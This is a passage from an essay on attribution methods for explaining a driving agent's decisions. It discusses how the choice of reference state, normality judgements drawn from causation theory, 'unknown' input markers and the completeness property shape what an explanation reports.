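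| Reference | Credit for the slow car | Credit for the empty left lane |
|---|---|---|
| No slow car, left lane empty | 1 | 0 |
| Slow car, left lane occupied | 0 | 1 |
| No slow car, left lane occupied | ½ | ½ |

The empty lane gets credit for the agent's decision only if the reference state has a car in that lane. Whether the absence counts as a reason therefore depends on whether a car there would have been normal.

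Halpern and Hitchcock reach a similar result without attributions. They rank possible situations by how normal they are. Something counts as a cause only if changing it can lead to a situation that lacks the effect and is at least as normal as what actually happened. Disagreements about the flowers then become disagreements about the ranking. Someone who regards inaction as always more normal than action will blame only the weather. If a watered garden ranks as high as a cool day, the neighbour is as much a cause as the weather, but so is every other neighbour who didn't water the flowers. A third view is that the neighbour's inaction was a cause only if there was reason to expect watering, such as a promise.

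On the third view, the explanation of the agent's decision should depend on the road. On a busy motorway, the left lane is usually full, so it makes sense to say the car overtook because a gap opened up. On a deserted country road, the car overtook because of the tractor in front.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what is supposed to happen. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant take the last pens from a receptionist's desk. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, but only the assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, people agreed that the professor caused the resulting problem (2.2 on average) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2). A later replication found a smaller difference in the same direction.

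For an agent, the two meanings can lead to very different explanations. Suppose a car is doing 35 m/s where the limit is 30 and it usually does 34. The explanation has to account for 1 m/s if the reference is the car's usual speed, but 5 m/s if the reference is the limit.

What is normal for one entry may also depend on the others. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) notes that two earlier accounts gave each variable a normal setting, while its own statements about normality can be conditional. A driving reference needs such conditions because a 60 m gap is normal at motorway speed but strange in a queue.

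### Can the analyst pick the answer?

If the reference is part of the question, an analyst can hide a feature's influence by choosing a different question. For example, a feature kept at its observed value gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest keeping features such as age at their observed values when explaining a loan rejection, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. But a lender that discriminates by age could use the same reference to conceal the discrimination.

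*The Explanation Game* proves that a feature which never affects the output gets zero attribution under any reference distribution, provided that the method breaks the correlations between known and unknown features. A dishonestly chosen reference can therefore hide a feature that the policy uses, but it cannot make an unused feature appear to matter. An auditor who suspects concealment can choose a reference that differs from the observation only in age. By completeness, the method then attributes any change in the output to age.

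Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation, rather than the analyst, to choose the references. They also show how to report many contrasts at once. For a highly educated person to whom a model gave a low chance of earning over $50,000, they grouped the references by the attributions each produced. Education had an attribution of −0.01 averaged over all the references, but +0.08 in a group containing 28% of them, −0.15 in a group containing 10%, and −0.47 in a group containing 2%. An analyst could have used any one of these figures to support a different explanation, which is harder when the reader sees all the groups and their sizes.

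Halpern and Hitchcock answer a similar worry about causation by treating what would happen under each possible change as a matter of fact, and the ranking of situations as more or less normal as a judgement that people can defend and criticise with reasons. A lawyer who says that a defendant caused some harm has to argue for the standard of normal conduct behind that claim. Similarly, what a policy does in each state is a fact, but the analyst should have to argue for the choice of reference state. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, goes further and calls an explanation mathematically underspecified unless it formally defines its context of use and discloses its technical assumptions.

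These answers address which situation to use as the reference, but not how to encode it. "An empty road" is a clear contrast, but the gap's attribution could still be either −0.1 or +0.4, depending on the encoding.

### The case for one canonical reference

Hentschel gives special status to the question of why the model's output differs from the best constant guess. He writes, "All other baseline choices incorporate additional information."

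This is a serious argument because it would restrain both sides in a dispute. Suppose a carmaker and an accident victim both explain the same decision. If either proposes an empty road or a cautious driver as the reference, the other can ask why. But the best constant guess follows from the data and the measure of error, without appealing to anyone's purpose. Hentschel allows other references, which he calls contextual, and gives the example of comparing a newborn girl's predicted adult height with the benchmark for girls.

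But that example also shows a weakness in the argument, because an average always belongs to some population. Someone who uses the average for all newborns already knows that the case is a newborn, and probably knows the country and decade too. For the braking agent, the average is 0.25 in the usual traffic and 0.05 in light traffic, and knowing which applies is also information.

The best guess also depends on how one measures error. The average minimises squared error, while the median minimises absolute error. In the usual traffic, half of the braking values are 0 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.25 and the median is 0. Switching from squared to absolute error therefore raises the amount to explain from 0.55 to 0.8.

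An "average" or "uninformed" reference is therefore one possible contrast among many. In his companion paper on Shapley values, Hentschel accepts that any set of references answers some contrast question, and he allows a decision threshold to replace the average output. An average may also be hard to understand. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) argues that using such an abstract value makes explanations opaque.

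A canonical reference is still useful as a convention when nobody has asked a more specific question. Heights above sea level, for example, are comparable because everyone measures from the same place, and this doesn't require sea level to be the absence of height.

### Teaching the agent what "unknown" means

Developers could also give the agent a reference that represents missing information. SVERL's objection to placeholders no longer applies if the agent learns in training what they mean. Developers would add an "unknown" marker to each vehicle slot, so that the slot can be occupied, empty or unknown, and hide slots at random throughout training.

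The hiding rate affects how often the agent sees the reference in which it knows nothing about traffic. If the agent has 31 slots and the developers hide each one half the time, all 31 are hidden in only about one state in two billion. If they instead draw a new hiding rate uniformly between 0 and 1 for each state, every number of hidden slots is equally likely, and all 31 are hidden in about one state in 32. This also suits the Shapley formula, which gives each number of known features the same total weight.

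With an "unknown" marker as the reference, an empty lane can get credit for the information it gives the agent. Suppose the agent brakes at 0.4 when it doesn't know whether a car is ahead, at 0 when the lane is clear and at 0.8 when a car is 20 m away. Compared with "unknown", seeing the clear lane contributes −0.4 and seeing the car contributes +0.4, whereas the clear lane would contribute 0 if the reference were an empty scene.

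"Unknown" still isn't neutral, and its effect depends on how the agent learned. An agent trained to imitate the braking rule by minimising squared error would brake at the average of 0.25 when the slot is unknown. One trained on rewards with a heavy penalty for crashes would probably brake harder, because not knowing what lies ahead is a reason to slow down. Baseline Shapley fits this reference better than integrated gradients because it switches whole slots, whereas integrated gradients would pass through half-unknown slots that never occurred in training.

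If the developers hide inputs from the start of training and deploy the resulting agent, the explanation describes the agent that needs explaining. If they retrain a copy of an existing agent, the explanation describes the copy. This matters for the earlier agent that watched only the brake lights, which agreed with the traffic light in 90% of states. A copy trained to imitate that agent with randomly hidden inputs will learn to use the traffic light when it cannot see the brake lights, and will then brake at 0.9 for a red light. The traffic light gets a credit of 0.2, which is correct for the copy and wrong for the original. Comparing the two agents on complete observations wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would act identically.

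Sundararajan and Najmi mention an older approach that retrains the model on every possible subset of the features. For 31 slots, this would mean training over two billion agents, each of which might drive differently, whereas random hiding needs only one. The agent's developers should still check whether learning to cope with hidden inputs has made it drive worse when it sees everything.

### Giving up completeness

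Some sceptics of integrated gradients would drop completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference. They doubt that any sensible method can meet it, and they see no reason to care about the model's gradient at the reference, far from the decision being explained. The alternative is to change one thing at a time and report how the output changes.

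Replacing one entry at a time gives up completeness but keeps two other properties. If F is the output, the effect of replacing entry i is F(x) minus F at the changed observation. An entry that F ignores still has no effect, and the effects for a sum of two models are still the sums of their separate effects. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman that only path methods combine these properties with completeness. Without completeness, there is no need for a path, so half-present cars don't have to be evaluated.

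Defenders of completeness reply that attributions without a fixed total aren't really shares of anything. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not just to find the top-ranked label. A braking command is such a number. If either of two cars would have been enough to stop the agent, removing one car at a time shows no effect, but completeness prevents the explanation from coming out blank. The sceptic can also remove cars in groups, but with 31 vehicles that means testing 465 pairs and 4,495 groups of three.

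Which method takes less computing time depends on how many inputs are changed separately. Integrated gradients with 100 points needs 100 gradients, however many entries there are, while changing each of 3,000 entries separately takes 3,000 evaluations. Changing 31 whole vehicles one at a time takes only 31 evaluations, so it takes less computing time than integrated gradients.

Changing one thing at a time still requires a reference, because each change needs a replacement value. But each result comes with an explicit comparison, so a reader is less likely to mistake it for a general measure of importance.

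In the overtaking example, this has the advantage that nobody has to decide how to divide the credit between the slow car and the empty lane. The agent would have stayed in its lane without the slow car, and it would also have stayed with a car on the left. However, it might also have stayed if there had been a fallen tree or a police car on the left. As with the neighbours who didn't water the flowers, the list of absences has no end, and we again need a judgement about what would have been normal to choose which ones to report.
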